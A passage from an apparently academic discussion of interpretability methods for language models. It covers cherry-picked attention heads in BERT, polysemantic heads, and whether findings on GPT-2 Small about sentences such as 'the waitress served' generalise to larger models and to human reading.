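Researchers also tend to choose heads with a pattern that people can recognise. The most striking heads in BERT may therefore differ from a typical head, and Clark and colleagues warn that they chose relations on which heads did particularly well. Reporting results for every head would show how typical the chosen ones are, and comparisons with random heads, like those of Sashida and colleagues, show whether they are unusually important. A selected head is enough to show that a behaviour exists in a model, as long as nobody concludes that most heads share it.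 Polysemantic heads make the problem harder, because even a well-chosen example may illustrate only one of a head's functions.

The objection that the models are too small is partly right. GPT-2 Small hardly distinguished "the waitress served" from "the customer served", but larger models in the same study did better, so an ability missing from a small model may well appear in a larger one. Findings that a model has an ability or mechanism can carry over better. The filler-gap mechanism carried over from one billion to 12 billion parameters, though even 12 billion is small compared with current commercial models.

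A small model can also be the better choice for studying how people read, though GPT-2 Small resembles early human reading for only one of the two kinds of sentence. In brain recordings, people at first react to "served" in much the same way whichever noun is the subject, as GPT-2 Small does, while the larger models more closely resemble people's final interpretation. People show the same delay with "devoured" and "devouring", but GPT-2 Small separated those easily.
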